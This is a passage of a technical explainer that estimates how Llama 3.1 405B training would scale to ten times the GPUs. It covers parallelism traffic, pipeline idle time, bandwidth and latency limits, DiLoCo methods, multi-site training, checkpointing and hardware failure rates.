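The next table gives the traffic per gradient step, using the formulas from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. D, T, P and E are the numbers of ways the developer splits the work by each method, and B is the batch size in tokens. L is the number of layers, d is the number of activation values per token between layers, and f is the larger number of activation values per token inside a layer's feed-forward part.

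| Method | When GPUs communicate | Words per step, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Once per step | 2 × parameters × (D − 1) |
| Tensor, one side | In every layer | 4 × B × L × d × (T − 1) |
| Tensor, both sides | In every layer | about 8 × B × L × √(f × d × T) |
| Pipeline | Between stages | 2 × B × d × (i × P − 1) |
| Expert | In every layer | 2 × B × d × (L − 1) × (E − 1) / E |

Combining methods multiplies their GPU counts but only adds their traffic. Falcon-180B used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Its batch had 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens. By the formulas, this combination sends about 1.6 × 10^14 words per step. On the same number of GPUs, data parallelism alone would send nine times as much, and half the GPUs would have no sequence to process. Tensor parallelism alone would send about 30 times as much as the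 combination, even with slicing along both sides. Pipeline parallelism alone could not use 4,096 GPUs, because Falcon-180B has only 80 layers.

For very large clusters, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that traffic is lowest when tensor parallelism grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, and data and pipeline parallelism each grow with the fourth root. With ten times the GPUs, that means about 3.2 times the tensor parallelism and 1.8 times each of the others. This split minimises only traffic and does not account for idle time in the pipeline, which is decisive for Llama.

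### Meta's division of the Llama run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* confirms that the main part of the run used 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism across 16,384 GPUs. Each of the 128 copies of the model occupied 128 GPUs and received 16 of the 2,048 sequences.

Chu and colleagues explain that with 16,384 GPUs and 2,048 sequences, eight GPUs have to share each sequence. Eight-way tensor parallelism does this within one server. They chose 16 pipeline stages so that the model would fit into memory. The alternative was FSDP with tensor parallelism and no pipeline, but a group processing a single sequence does too little calculation to cover the time needed to fetch the weights. Meta did use a form of FSDP across the 128 copies of the model. It sharded the gradients and the optimiser's data, but each GPU kept its gathered weights for the backward pass, which avoided a second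 transfer.

The schedule was interleaved, and each GPU held eight blocks, most with one layer each. Meta originally planned 128 layers. It removed one from the first stage, which also converts tokens into activations, and one from the last, which also converts activations into predictions. On a scaled-down model, this rebalancing raised throughput by 6.5%.

With Meta's numbers, the table's formulas give each GPU about 6 billion words of data-parallel traffic per step and about 4 billion words of pipeline traffic. The formula for tensor parallelism gives 59 billion, but it assumes one exchange per layer in each direction. Llama's layers need two, so the real figure is nearer 120 billion, which is a good reason to keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links. Data parallelism can use the slowest links because its exchange happens once per step and can largely overlap with calculation.

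The bubble formula closely matches Meta's measurements. With 16 microbatches of one sequence each, it predicts 15 turns of idle time for every 128 turns of work, or 12%, and Chu and colleagues measured 12%. (The 10% given earlier for the same schedule is idle time as a share of total time.) When Meta trained on 8,192 GPUs with the same batch, each copy had 32 sequences. The formula predicts 6% for that run, and the measured figure was 5%.

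Those two configurations are a small test of strong scaling. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs reduced each GPU's rate from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP per second, so doubling the hardware made the steps 1.86 times faster. The larger bubble alone would limit the speedup to 1.90 times, so it accounts for most of the shortfall from a doubling in speed.

### The same batch on ten times the GPUs

Suppose Meta had kept the batch at 2,048 sequences and used the additional GPUs to hold more copies of the model. With 1,280 copies, the average would be 1.6 sequences per copy. Some copies would get two sequences and others one, and those with one would have to wait for those with two.

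So few sequences can't keep a 16-stage pipeline busy. If one turn is the time eight GPUs need to carry one sequence through one block, forwards and backwards, Meta's step lasts 143 turns, 128 of work and 15 of waiting. In the enlarged cluster, a sequence still has to pass through all 128 blocks in order, which takes 128 turns, and the second sequence finishes one turn later, so the step lasts 129 turns. Even if every transfer were instantaneous, ten times the GPUs would shorten the step by only 10%, and the GPUs would be idle 90% of the time on average.

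Better schedules don't help much here. Interleaving can't fill the pipeline when there are fewer microbatches than stages, because each GPU finishes its sequences and then waits for them to return. ZB-H2 would need 31 microbatches per copy. Meta wrote its own schedule to allow fewer microbatches than stages, which removed a software restriction but not the idle time. When Meta moved to sequences of 131,072 tokens, the same batch held only 128 sequences, one per copy. Chu and colleagues describe the resulting bubble as "unbearable".

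Lengthening the pipeline doesn't help either. With one block on each GPU, the pipeline would have 128 stages, and the 16 sequences would take 127 + 16 = 143 turns. This is the same amount of time as before, but with eight times as many GPUs.

Pipeline parallelism is limited because a sequence is in only one stage at a time, apart from any weight calculations that a zero-bubble schedule postpones. To keep 163,840 GPUs busy with 2,048 sequences, 80 GPUs must work on each sequence at once. Tensor parallelism can do that, and so can context parallelism, which cuts each sequence into pieces. (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat context parallelism as data parallelism with some additional communication.) Expert parallelism isn't available because Llama 3.1 405B has no separate experts.

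| Division | GPUs | Sequences per copy | Idle share | Step length, ignoring transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's run | 16,384 | 16 | 10% | 1 |
| Ten times the copies | 163,840 | 1.6 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 128 pipeline stages | 131,072 | 16 | 89% | 1 |
| 80-way tensor | 163,840 | 16 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 8-way tensor, 10-way context | 163,840 | 16 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 8-way tensor, 4-way context, 2.5 times the batch | 163,840 | 16 | 10% | 0.25 |

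An 80-way tensor group would span ten servers, so the exchanges in every layer would cross the slower network. If Meta sliced the matrices along one side, each GPU would receive slightly more than its original 120 billion words while doing a tenth of the calculation. Slicing along both sides would reduce the traffic, but the GPUs would still have to pause for it in every layer.

Context parallelism looks more promising. Meta used it to split long sequences among 16 GPUs, so that each GPU still handled 8,192 tokens of each sequence. Most of a layer processes each token separately and needs no extra communication between GPUs. For attention, each GPU has to collect the keys and values, the numbers that let one token draw on another, for the whole sequence. In Llama, these total only 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, an eighth of the activations.

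Attention compares each token with the ones before it, so later tokens require more computation. To balance the work, Meta cut each sequence into twice as many pieces as there were GPUs sharing it and gave each GPU one early piece and one late one. The work was still uneven because attention in Llama 3 stops at the boundaries between documents, which vary in length. In long-context runs on 8,192 GPUs, this splitting, called context parallelism, caused waits that took up 7.6% of the total time. About two-thirds of that was spent waiting for the slowest GPU in the group.

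Meta also found that attention ran more efficiently with longer sequences, reaching up to 95% of single-GPU efficiency with 131,072 tokens. Splitting Llama's usual 8,192-token sequences ten ways would leave about 819 tokens on each GPU (a real system would probably use 8 or 16 pieces, which divide the sequence evenly). Tensor and pipeline traffic per GPU would fall to a tenth, in line with the calculation, but the data-parallel exchange would stay at about 6 billion words because every GPU would hold as many weights as before.

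The table's last row shows the compromise from the discussion of batch size. The batch would have 5,120 sequences, or 16 for each of 320 copies, and four-way context parallelism would leave each GPU with 2,048 tokens of every sequence it works on. Each GPU would then do a quarter of its original calculation per step, leaving less time in which to hide the transfer of the same 6 billion words.

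## When moving data takes longer than calculating

Moving data takes time, and some of the traffic doesn't shrink when a developer adds GPUs to a fixed batch. If transfers were instantaneous, ten-way context parallelism would let 163,840 GPUs finish each Llama step in a tenth of the time.

### Comparing transfer time with arithmetic time

The same test works for every link, from a GPU's connection to its own memory to the cables between servers:

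transfer time = bytes to move / bandwidth

arithmetic time = operations to perform / calculation rate

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can move per second. If a GPU can calculate with one piece of data while the next is arriving, the job takes as long as the slower of the transfer and the calculation. If the calculation has to wait for the data, the job takes as long as both combined.

Suppose a step has 5 seconds of calculation and 1 second of data transfer. It takes 5 seconds if the transfer fully overlaps with the calculation and 6 seconds if they don't overlap at all. If ten times as many GPUs cut the calculation to 0.5 seconds while the transfer still takes 1 second, the step takes 1 second with overlap and 1.5 seconds without. The step is then five times faster with overlap and four times faster without, instead of ten times faster.

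Engineers often express the same test as arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a job performs for each byte it moves. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, use it in what engineers call the roofline formula:

calculation rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (arithmetic intensity × bandwidth)

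Their benchmark replaces the calculations in a training run with pauses of the length that this formula predicts, to study communication separately. On one eight-GPU server of the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, a real training program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark. The formula assumes perfect overlap and ignores many smaller operations, so it gives a minimum time.

### Inside a GPU

Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes MKN multiply-accumulates, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition. The GPU also has to read both matrices from memory and write the result, which moves at least MK + KN + MN numbers.

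At 8-bit precision, where each number takes up one byte, an H100 can perform about 10^15 multiply-accumulates and move 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph divide the first figure by the second and get 299 multiply-accumulates per byte. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-accumulates and moves 3n² bytes. That is n/3 multiply-accumulates per byte, which reaches 299 when n is about 896. With smaller matrices, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for memory.

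Meta trained in a 16-bit format, in which an H100 calculates half as fast. This lowers the requirement to 148 multiply-accumulates per byte, but each number takes up two bytes. The two changes cancel out, so the critical side is still just under 900.

Dividing a step among more GPUs shrinks the matrices that each GPU multiplies. If a developer halves all three dimensions of a matrix multiplication, each GPU has an eighth of the calculation but a quarter of the data, so it does half as much arithmetic per byte. Cutting only one dimension eventually lowers arithmetic per byte further, because that ratio depends mostly on the smallest dimension. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that, for a given amount of work per GPU, data movement is lowest when all three dimensions are equal.

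The next table applies this to the divisions from the previous section. It uses one of the square weight matrices (16,384 × 16,384) in the attention part of each Llama layer and assumes the GPU moves each number only once.

| Division | Tokens × inputs × outputs on each GPU | Multiply-accumulates per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's run, 8-way tensor | 8,192 × 16,384 × 2,048 | 745 |
| 8-way tensor, 4-way context | 2,048 × 16,384 × 2,048 | 482 |
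| 8-way tensor, 10-way context | 819 × 16,384 × 2,048 | 282 |
| 80-way tensor, one side | 8,192 × 16,384 × 205 | 99 |

Only the 80-way tensor split falls below 148, which would limit this multiplication to two-thirds of the peak rate. Llama's feed-forward matrices, which contain most of the weights, are about three times as wide, so they would stay above 148 even when split 80 ways.

Calculating the gradient of the weights is more demanding. For each sequence, the GPU reads the running total of the gradient from memory, adds to it and writes it back. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, if each gradient value is two bytes, an H100 has to process about 590 tokens at a time to keep this memory traffic from taking longer than the calculation. Ten-way context parallelism gives each GPU 819 tokens, which is enough, but a 16-way split would give it only 512. Storing the running total at four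 bytes per value, a common precaution against rounding errors, would double the requirement. Memory traffic would therefore slow some of the work on the larger cluster, but it wouldn't prevent most of the speed-up.

### Between GPUs

The network is a more serious constraint. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the traffic that training generates, starts with the payload, which is the size of the data itself, regardless of how it is sent. For gradients, the payload is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per value.

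In Meta's run, each GPU held a 128th of the model, or about 3.2 billion weights. At 2 bytes per value, the gradients for those weights take up 6.3 gigabytes. In an all-reduce, each GPU receives almost twice that, 12.6 gigabytes, which takes 0.25 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second, or only 4% of a 6.3-second step.

With ten times as many GPUs and the same batch size, the exchange still takes 0.25 seconds, but that is now 40% as long as the calculation, which takes 0.63 seconds.

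The other kinds of traffic behave differently. This table assumes 2 bytes per value, 50 gigabytes per second per GPU over the network, and 450 gigabytes per second in each direction over the H100's NVLink. The second column of times is for ten-way context parallelism.

| Traffic received by each GPU | Link | Meta's run | Ten times the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and updated weights | Network | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |
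| Activations between pipeline stages | Network | 0.17 s | 0.02 s |
| Partial results in tensor parallelism | NVLink | 0.53 s | 0.05 s |
| Keys and values for attention | Network | none | 0.03 s |
| Length of the step, scaled in proportion | | 6.3 s | 0.63 s |

The 0.25 seconds lengthens the step only by the part that doesn't overlap with calculation. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, so the GPUs can exchange those while they calculate the rest. Frameworks usually collect gradients into buckets and send each bucket as soon as it's full. Raffi and colleagues' benchmark, for example, sends the gradients of an image model in 50 buckets of 25 megabytes. After the update, the new weights can arrive layer by layer during the next forward pass.

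Communication rarely overlaps completely with calculation. A GPU in Meta's pipeline can't finish a layer's gradient until the last of its 16 sequences has passed back through that layer, so the gradient exchange is concentrated near the end of the step. Tensor-parallel exchanges are even harder to overlap with calculation, because the next calculation depends on their result.

If the GPUs hide the whole gradient exchange, the step on the larger cluster takes about 0.66 seconds, including the time for the keys and values, which is 9.5 times as fast as before. If they hide none of it, the step takes about 0.89 seconds, which is 7.1 times as fast. The run would last between 7.1 and 9.6 days, provided nothing else slows it down.

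The compromise with 2.5 times the batch and four-way context parallelism depends less on overlap, because each step has about 1.6 seconds of calculation to overlap with the same 0.25 seconds of communication. Allowing for the additional tokens, the run would be 8.3 times faster with complete overlap and 7.4 times faster without any.

Dividing the work badly reduces the speedup much more. In an 80-way tensor group, each GPU would still spend 0.53 seconds receiving about as many partial results over NVLink as in the original run. Even if the GPUs in each server first combined their results, sending the combined results across the network would take another 0.6 seconds. Neither transfer can easily overlap with the remaining 0.6 seconds of calculation, so the step would take about 1.7 seconds and the run would be less than four times faster.

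These figures also assume that the network delivers its full rated speed. Gopalan and Ali (2026), in *When Scaling Fails*, describe production clusters where it doesn't. Many networks have several tiers of switches, and the upper tiers can't carry all the traffic that the lower ones can send. An all-reduce may then overload a few shared links even though the average load looks low. Gopalan and Ali also report that small changes in congestion can make a run switch between being limited by calculation and by communication, so step times keep changing.

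Meta's original run had a large margin against slow communication. Its 6.3-second step could in principle hide the gradient exchange even at 2 gigabytes per second. A 0.63-second step needs at least 20 gigabytes per second, or 40% of the rated speed, and more if part of the step is unavailable for overlap. A developer planning a run with such short steps should therefore measure the speed of a full-size all-reduce rather than rely on the network cards' rated speed.

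### Bandwidth limits and latency limits

Every transfer also has a latency, a delay that occurs however little data it involves:

time for one transfer ≈ latency + bytes / bandwidth

A message between servers over InfiniBand, a common type of cluster network, has a latency of about 1 microsecond. At 50 gigabytes per second, a 25-megabyte bucket takes 500 microseconds to send, so the latency hardly matters. For messages smaller than 50 kilobytes, the latency is longer than the sending time.

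Matrix multiplications have a minimum duration too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that on an A100, the H100's predecessor, no multiplication took less than about 4.5 microseconds with Nvidia's standard software, however small it was. They allow about the same time for the communication that follows, and so assume a total of 9 microseconds for each operation in a sequence.

Adding GPUs adds network links, which raises total bandwidth but doesn't reduce latency. When bandwidth is the limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Ten times as many GPUs would then process data 4.6 to 5.6 times faster. When latency is the limit, utilisation falls in inverse proportion to the number of GPUs itself, so ten times as many GPUs produce no speed-up.

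It's easy to estimate how close a given run is to the latency limit. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer has two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass that must happen one after another. For Llama 3.1 405B at a constant batch size:

4 × 126 layers × 9 microseconds × 0.93 million steps ≈ 4,200 seconds, or 1.2 hours

Adding GPUs could not make the run faster than this without larger batches, lower latency or a different model. The true minimum time is probably a few times longer, because a Llama layer contains more than two operations in sequence. Keeping the GPUs well utilised would also triple the calculated minimum, to about 3.5 hours, because a full pipeline takes longer to process a batch than the fastest possible pass through the layers.

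Still, 1.2 hours is about 1/1,400 of the original 68 days. On the larger cluster, latency would account for about 4.5 milliseconds of a 630-millisecond step, so it doesn't explain why ten times as many GPUs give less than a tenfold speed-up. Bandwidth, idle time and the critical batch size matter far more at this scale. Latency becomes decisive for much larger models, which have more layers and need more steps.

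### Larger groups of GPUs on fast links

One way to reduce transfer time is to connect more GPUs with the fastest links. In Meta's cluster, those links connected GPUs only in groups of eight.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, one of the systems that Raffi and colleagues tested, connects 72 GPUs in a single rack. Every GPU has a link to each of 18 switch chips, so any two GPUs can communicate without leaving the NVLink network. Each GPU has a total NVLink bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, or about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. An A100 server connects eight GPUs, each with 300 gigabytes per second in each direction.

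The larger group is a bigger improvement than the faster links, because the GPUs have also become faster. Nvidia lists the rack at 360 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit formats. If that figure includes the usual doubling for matrices with a pattern of zeros, each GPU can perform about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100 but has only twice the NVLink bandwidth. Each GPU therefore has slightly less NVLink bandwidth per operation than an H100, but the group is nine times as large.

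For the Llama run, a rack of this size could hold 64 GPUs that work on the same sequence, for example with eight-way tensor and eight-way context parallelism. All the exchanges within a layer would then stay on fast links. The gradients would still have to travel between racks, but the developer would have more ways to reduce that traffic. With 16-way tensor parallelism, each GPU would hold half as many weights, which would halve the 0.25 seconds spent exchanging gradients. But each GPU would have about twice as much tensor-parallel traffic for the same amount of calculation.

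Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, use a different layout. A TPU pod can contain thousands of chips, each linked directly to its neighbours in a grid. This makes the fast group much larger than a rack, but data for a distant chip must pass through other chips, so the developer has to assign tasks that exchange data to chips that are close together.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated training on H100s with NVLink bandwidth between all GPUs. They looked for the largest three-month run in which the GPUs kept at least 80% of the utilisation that a single GPU can sustain. For models without mixture-of-experts layers, the faster links made that run about 20 times larger, measured in training compute. Cutting latency tenfold without the faster links made it five times larger, and combining the two made it about 2,500 times larger. Once the links are fast enough, latency becomes the next limit,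 so a forecast that considers only bandwidth will soon overestimate the benefit of improving it.

### Synchronising less often

A developer can also avoid exchanging gradients after every step. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for this in 2023 called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). It divides the cluster into groups, each with a complete copy of the model, and works as follows:

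1. Every group starts from the same weights and takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text.
2. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The groups average these differences.
3. A second optimiser, which uses momentum, treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the starting weights with it.
4. Every group receives the updated weights and begins the next H steps.

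The groups communicate once every H steps instead of every step, so their total traffic falls by a factor of H. But ordinary DiLoCo still sends everything at once, and the GPUs wait during the transfer. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different times. Training continues while a fragment is in transit, and the groups apply the update a few steps late.

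DiLoCo changes what the model learns as well as when the GPUs communicate. After the first step, each group calculates its gradients at slightly different weights, so averaging the groups' weights isn't equivalent to averaging gradients calculated at the same weights. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats the resulting loss of quality as a tradeoff for less communication.

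DiLoCo mainly removes traffic between groups of model copies, so it helps most when the links between groups are slow, and less inside a single cluster. Suppose Meta had divided its 128 copies of the model into eight DiLoCo groups of 16. The copies within each group would still exchange gradients at every step, and each GPU would receive 1.88 words per weight instead of 1.98. Removing that exchange would require 128 groups of one copy each. Even then, with ten-way context parallelism, the ten GPUs that share a sequence would have to combine their gradients at every step.

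### The effect on model quality

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters using data parallelism and DiLoCo, with one to eight groups that synchronised every 30 steps. They tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each method, then used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

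With more than one group, DiLoCo usually gave a higher loss than data parallelism in small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. With eight groups, the gap fell from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. With two groups, DiLoCo had the lower loss at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

Other experiments found a larger penalty. *AutoLoCo* (2026), which introduces a version of DiLoCo that adjusts how often the groups synchronise, reports a loss of 2.802 for DiLoCo and 2.723 for data parallelism. AutoLoCo reached 2.784 with 73 synchronisations instead of DiLoCo's 100. The paper reports a clearer saving in communication than in total running time.

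| Experiment | Number of parameters | DiLoCo groups | Loss with data parallelism | Loss with DiLoCo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 2 | 2.326 | 2.323 | −0.1% |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 4 | 2.326 | 2.332 | +0.3% |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 2.326 | 2.351 | +1.1% |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 | 2.090 | 2.086 | −0.2% |
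| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 2.090 | 2.096 | +0.3% |

Making up a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute. In Charles and colleagues' data-parallel runs, going from 4 billion to 10 billion parameters took 6.25 times the compute and lowered the loss by 0.134. At that rate, closing the 0.006 gap for four groups would take about 9% more compute. A similar calculation for eight groups at 2.4 billion parameters gives about 28%. A developer who uses eight groups to connect more hardware could therefore lose a noticeable part of the benefit of that hardware.

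The negative differences in the table seem to come from DiLoCo's second optimiser rather than from splitting the run into groups. Charles and colleagues also tried DiLoCo with a single group, which keeps the second optimiser but saves no communication. This gave a lower loss than data parallelism at every model size. At 10 billion parameters, the loss was 2.086, the same as with two groups. A developer could add the second optimiser to an ordinary run in one cluster.

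DiLoCo may also reduce the number of steps. In the same experiments, the batch size that gave the lowest loss was larger with DiLoCo than with data parallelism. Based on the fitted formulas, it was about three times as large for two groups and four to five times as large for four groups at 10 billion parameters. If this held at Llama's scale, a developer could use larger batches and take fewer steps. But the batch size with the lowest loss isn't the critical batch size, so the earlier estimate of 113 million tokens can't simply be multiplied by these ratios.

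The length of Llama's training is less of a concern than its size. Charles and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and DiLoCo's results relative to data parallelism hardly changed. Llama used about 39 tokens per parameter, well within that range. But it has 405 billion parameters, 40 times as many as the largest model they tested.

### Letting the groups run independently

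*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes the requirement that all groups synchronise together, so each group trains without waiting for the others. Each group sends fragments of its weights to a central program, which combines the fragments that have arrived and sends back an update. The program can wait briefly for slower groups when there is time to spare, and groups that have processed more text have more influence on the update.

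The team compared this with data parallelism on models of up to 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight decoupled groups averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for data parallelism, and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 58.7. The decoupled groups needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

After both models received the same further training, the results were less even. The decoupled model scored 18.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the data-parallel model scored 21.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the decoupled model scored 35.4 and the data-parallel model 23.8. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that individual benchmark scores are noisy. The averages rule out a severe drop in quality, but they can't reliably reveal a 0.3% difference in loss. The team notes that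 Acker and colleagues found DiLoCo clearly worse than data parallelism in 2025, so good results seem to depend on the details of the method and its settings.

One experiment tested whether additional hardware shortens training. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four groups of hardware. They temporarily added up to 12 more groups at other locations, during the part of the run that accounted for half of the total training compute.

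| Additional groups | Ideal training time | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The times are relative to a run with no additional groups, and the ideal times are calculated by dividing half the work among the larger number of groups. Decoupled DiLoCo matched the ideal time in every case, with no clear loss of benchmark performance. Data parallelism became slower when the team added up to four groups, because exchanging gradients over long distances took more time than the extra GPUs saved.

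This is strong evidence that DiLoCo can remove the communication penalty between distant groups, but not the limit on batch size. Each additional group increased the number of tokens per step, and the run finished sooner because it needed fewer steps. A small model with a modest batch can tolerate this increase more easily than Llama, whose original batch was already about 15% of its critical batch size.

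*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) aims to reduce the remaining waiting time by letting the groups' weights differ slightly instead of forcing an exact match at each synchronisation. Much of the communication can then take place during training. In its experiments, GPU utilisation improved and learning was comparable to or closely matched that of ordinary DiLoCo. However, training can become unstable if the groups' weights differ too much.

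### Training across several sites

Developers have a practical reason to train across several sites. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*, a Microsoft paper, says it is hard to house tens of thousands of GPUs in one data centre, partly because one site may not have enough power. If a developer can get ten times the GPUs only by combining sites, the alternative to DiLoCo may be a smaller cluster rather than a better-connected one.

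Training over long distances already works for models of moderate size. Senghaas (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that collaborators around the world trained with a method based on DiLoCo. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 2 bytes per weight, sending one copy of that model over such a connection takes 38 to 96 seconds, so exchanging gradients after every step would have been far too slow.

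Training Llama 3.1 405B would need much faster connections. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth at which the GPUs would spend half their time calculating. Data parallelism needed 126.5 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo needed 2 gigabits per second when synchronising every 100 steps and 0.7 when synchronising every 300. But the simulation assumed that each step takes 26 seconds. All these figures would be about four times higher with Meta's 6.3-second steps, and about 41 times higher with 0.63-second steps. With 0.63-second steps, DiLoCo synchronising every 100 steps would need about 80 gigabits per second to keep the GPUs calculating half the time.

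To hide the communication completely, a site would have to send and receive the whole model while it calculates the steps between synchronisations. At the Google team's interval of 24 steps, that means moving 810 gigabytes each way in about 15 seconds, or roughly 430 gigabits per second in each direction. This is far more than the capacity of the connections in the four-region experiment, but only slightly more than that of a single GPU's network link in Meta's cluster.

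## Storage, breakdowns and slow machines

The remaining traffic in a training run is between the cluster and its storage. Reading the training text takes almost no time, even on a very large cluster. Saving checkpoints takes longer, and a larger cluster has to save them more often because it breaks down more often.

### Reading the training data

Each token of text is stored as a number. Llama 3 has 128,000 different tokens, too many for a two-byte number, so four bytes per token is a reasonable assumption. A batch of 16.8 million tokens then takes up 67 megabytes, and reading one every 6.3 seconds requires about 11 megabytes per second for the whole cluster. Meta's storage could sustain 2 terabytes per second, almost 200,000 times as much. Ten times as many GPUs would need about 107 megabytes per second, still negligible.

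Images and video contain far more bytes per token than text. Suppose a one-minute video takes up 40 megabytes, and training uses one frame per second, with each frame turned into 256 tokens. That is about 2,600 bytes per token. Training a model of Llama's size would then require reading about 7 gigabytes per second on the original cluster and 70 on the larger one, which Meta's storage could still supply. But a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 1/400 of the calculation per token, so the same GPUs would process the video 400 times as fast. The original cluster would then need 2.8 terabytes per second, more than the storage could sustain. Reading data is therefore mainly a problem for small models trained on large files.

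The servers' ordinary processors (CPUs) have to decompress images and video, and they can be too slow even when storage is fast enough. *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026), a set of formulas for estimating the performance of machine-learning systems, treats CPU speed as a separate limit. A developer should check both that storage has enough bandwidth and that the CPUs can prepare each batch before the GPUs need it.

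Many small files can also cause trouble. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) explains that starting a Python program on tens of thousands of processors overloads the server that keeps track of files, because every process opens thousands of them. To solve this at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, he copies the software to a few machines, which pass it on to others. Copying took about 3 minutes for 512 machines and 12.5 minutes for 4,096.

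### Saving a checkpoint

A checkpoint has to contain the weights and the optimiser's data. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, so with four bytes per number a checkpoint needs 12 bytes per weight. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 4.9 terabytes, which takes 2.4 seconds to write at 2 terabytes per second. The size depends on the model, so the larger cluster would also need 2.4 seconds with the same storage. That is less than half of one step on the original cluster, but almost four steps on the larger one, where each step takes 0.63 seconds.

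The real pause can be much longer than this estimate, which assumes that the storage runs at full speed and that the GPUs save each number only once. Foreman measured a 23.6-second pause for a 20-billion-parameter model with a 232-gigabyte checkpoint, a rate of only about 10 gigabytes per second. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives checkpoint sizes of 1 megabyte to 4 gigabytes per GPU. If every GPU had saved 4 gigabytes, writing the checkpoint would have taken 33 seconds.

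Asynchronous saving shortens the pause. The GPUs copy their state to the servers' main memory and continue training while the CPUs write it to storage. In Foreman's tests, this reduced the pause from 23.6 seconds to 5.4. But the background writing used the same network as the training traffic, and on 512 or more servers, the job crashed when too many machines wrote at once. He recommends limiting the number of simultaneous writers and marking a checkpoint as complete only at the end, so that a restart never loads a partial one.

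### Why larger clusters break down more often

One broken GPU can stop the whole run, because each step needs gradients from every copy of the model. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of the Llama run. Of these, 47 were planned, mostly for maintenance, and 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

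If GPUs fail independently of one another,

time between interruptions = time between interruptions per GPU / number of GPUs

In Meta's run, each GPU caused an interruption about once every 50,700 hours, or 5.8 years. At that rate, a run with 163,840 GPUs would be interrupted every 19 minutes.

Other figures from Meta give different failure rates. Futuriom's *Clockwork.io Guarantees AI Training Uptime* (2026) quotes a projection by Meta's researchers of 1.8 hours between failures for 16,384 GPUs and 0.23 hours for 131,072. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a run on about 32,000 GPUs.

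| Source of the rate | Hours per GPU | 16,384 GPUs | 163,840 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection quoted by Futuriom | 29,500 | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50,700 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| Run on 32,000 GPUs | 83,500 | 5.1 hours | 31 minutes |

The formula is approximate because some interruptions don't come from a single machine. Software bugs caused 13% of Meta's unexpected interruptions, and a bug may stop a small cluster as often as a large one. Reliability also changes as engineers find and remove causes of failure. Faulty GPU processors were once the main cause of interruptions in Meta's large runs, but Salpekar and colleagues report that they caused only 7.4% of interruptions after Meta began isolating suspicious GPUs more aggressively.

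### How often to save

After an interruption, the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats everything since then. Saving more often means repeating less work but pausing more. If *c* is the pause for each checkpoint, *t* the interval between checkpoints and *M* the time between interruptions, the share of time lost is

loss = c / t + t / (2M)

The second term assumes that an interruption comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young-Daly formula:

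t = √(2 × c × M)

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* applies this to the Llama run. If each checkpoint pauses training for about 2.4 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints is about 4 minutes, and 2.1% of training time is lost. Using ten times as many GPUs would divide the best interval by √10, or about 3.2, and multiply the loss by the same factor.

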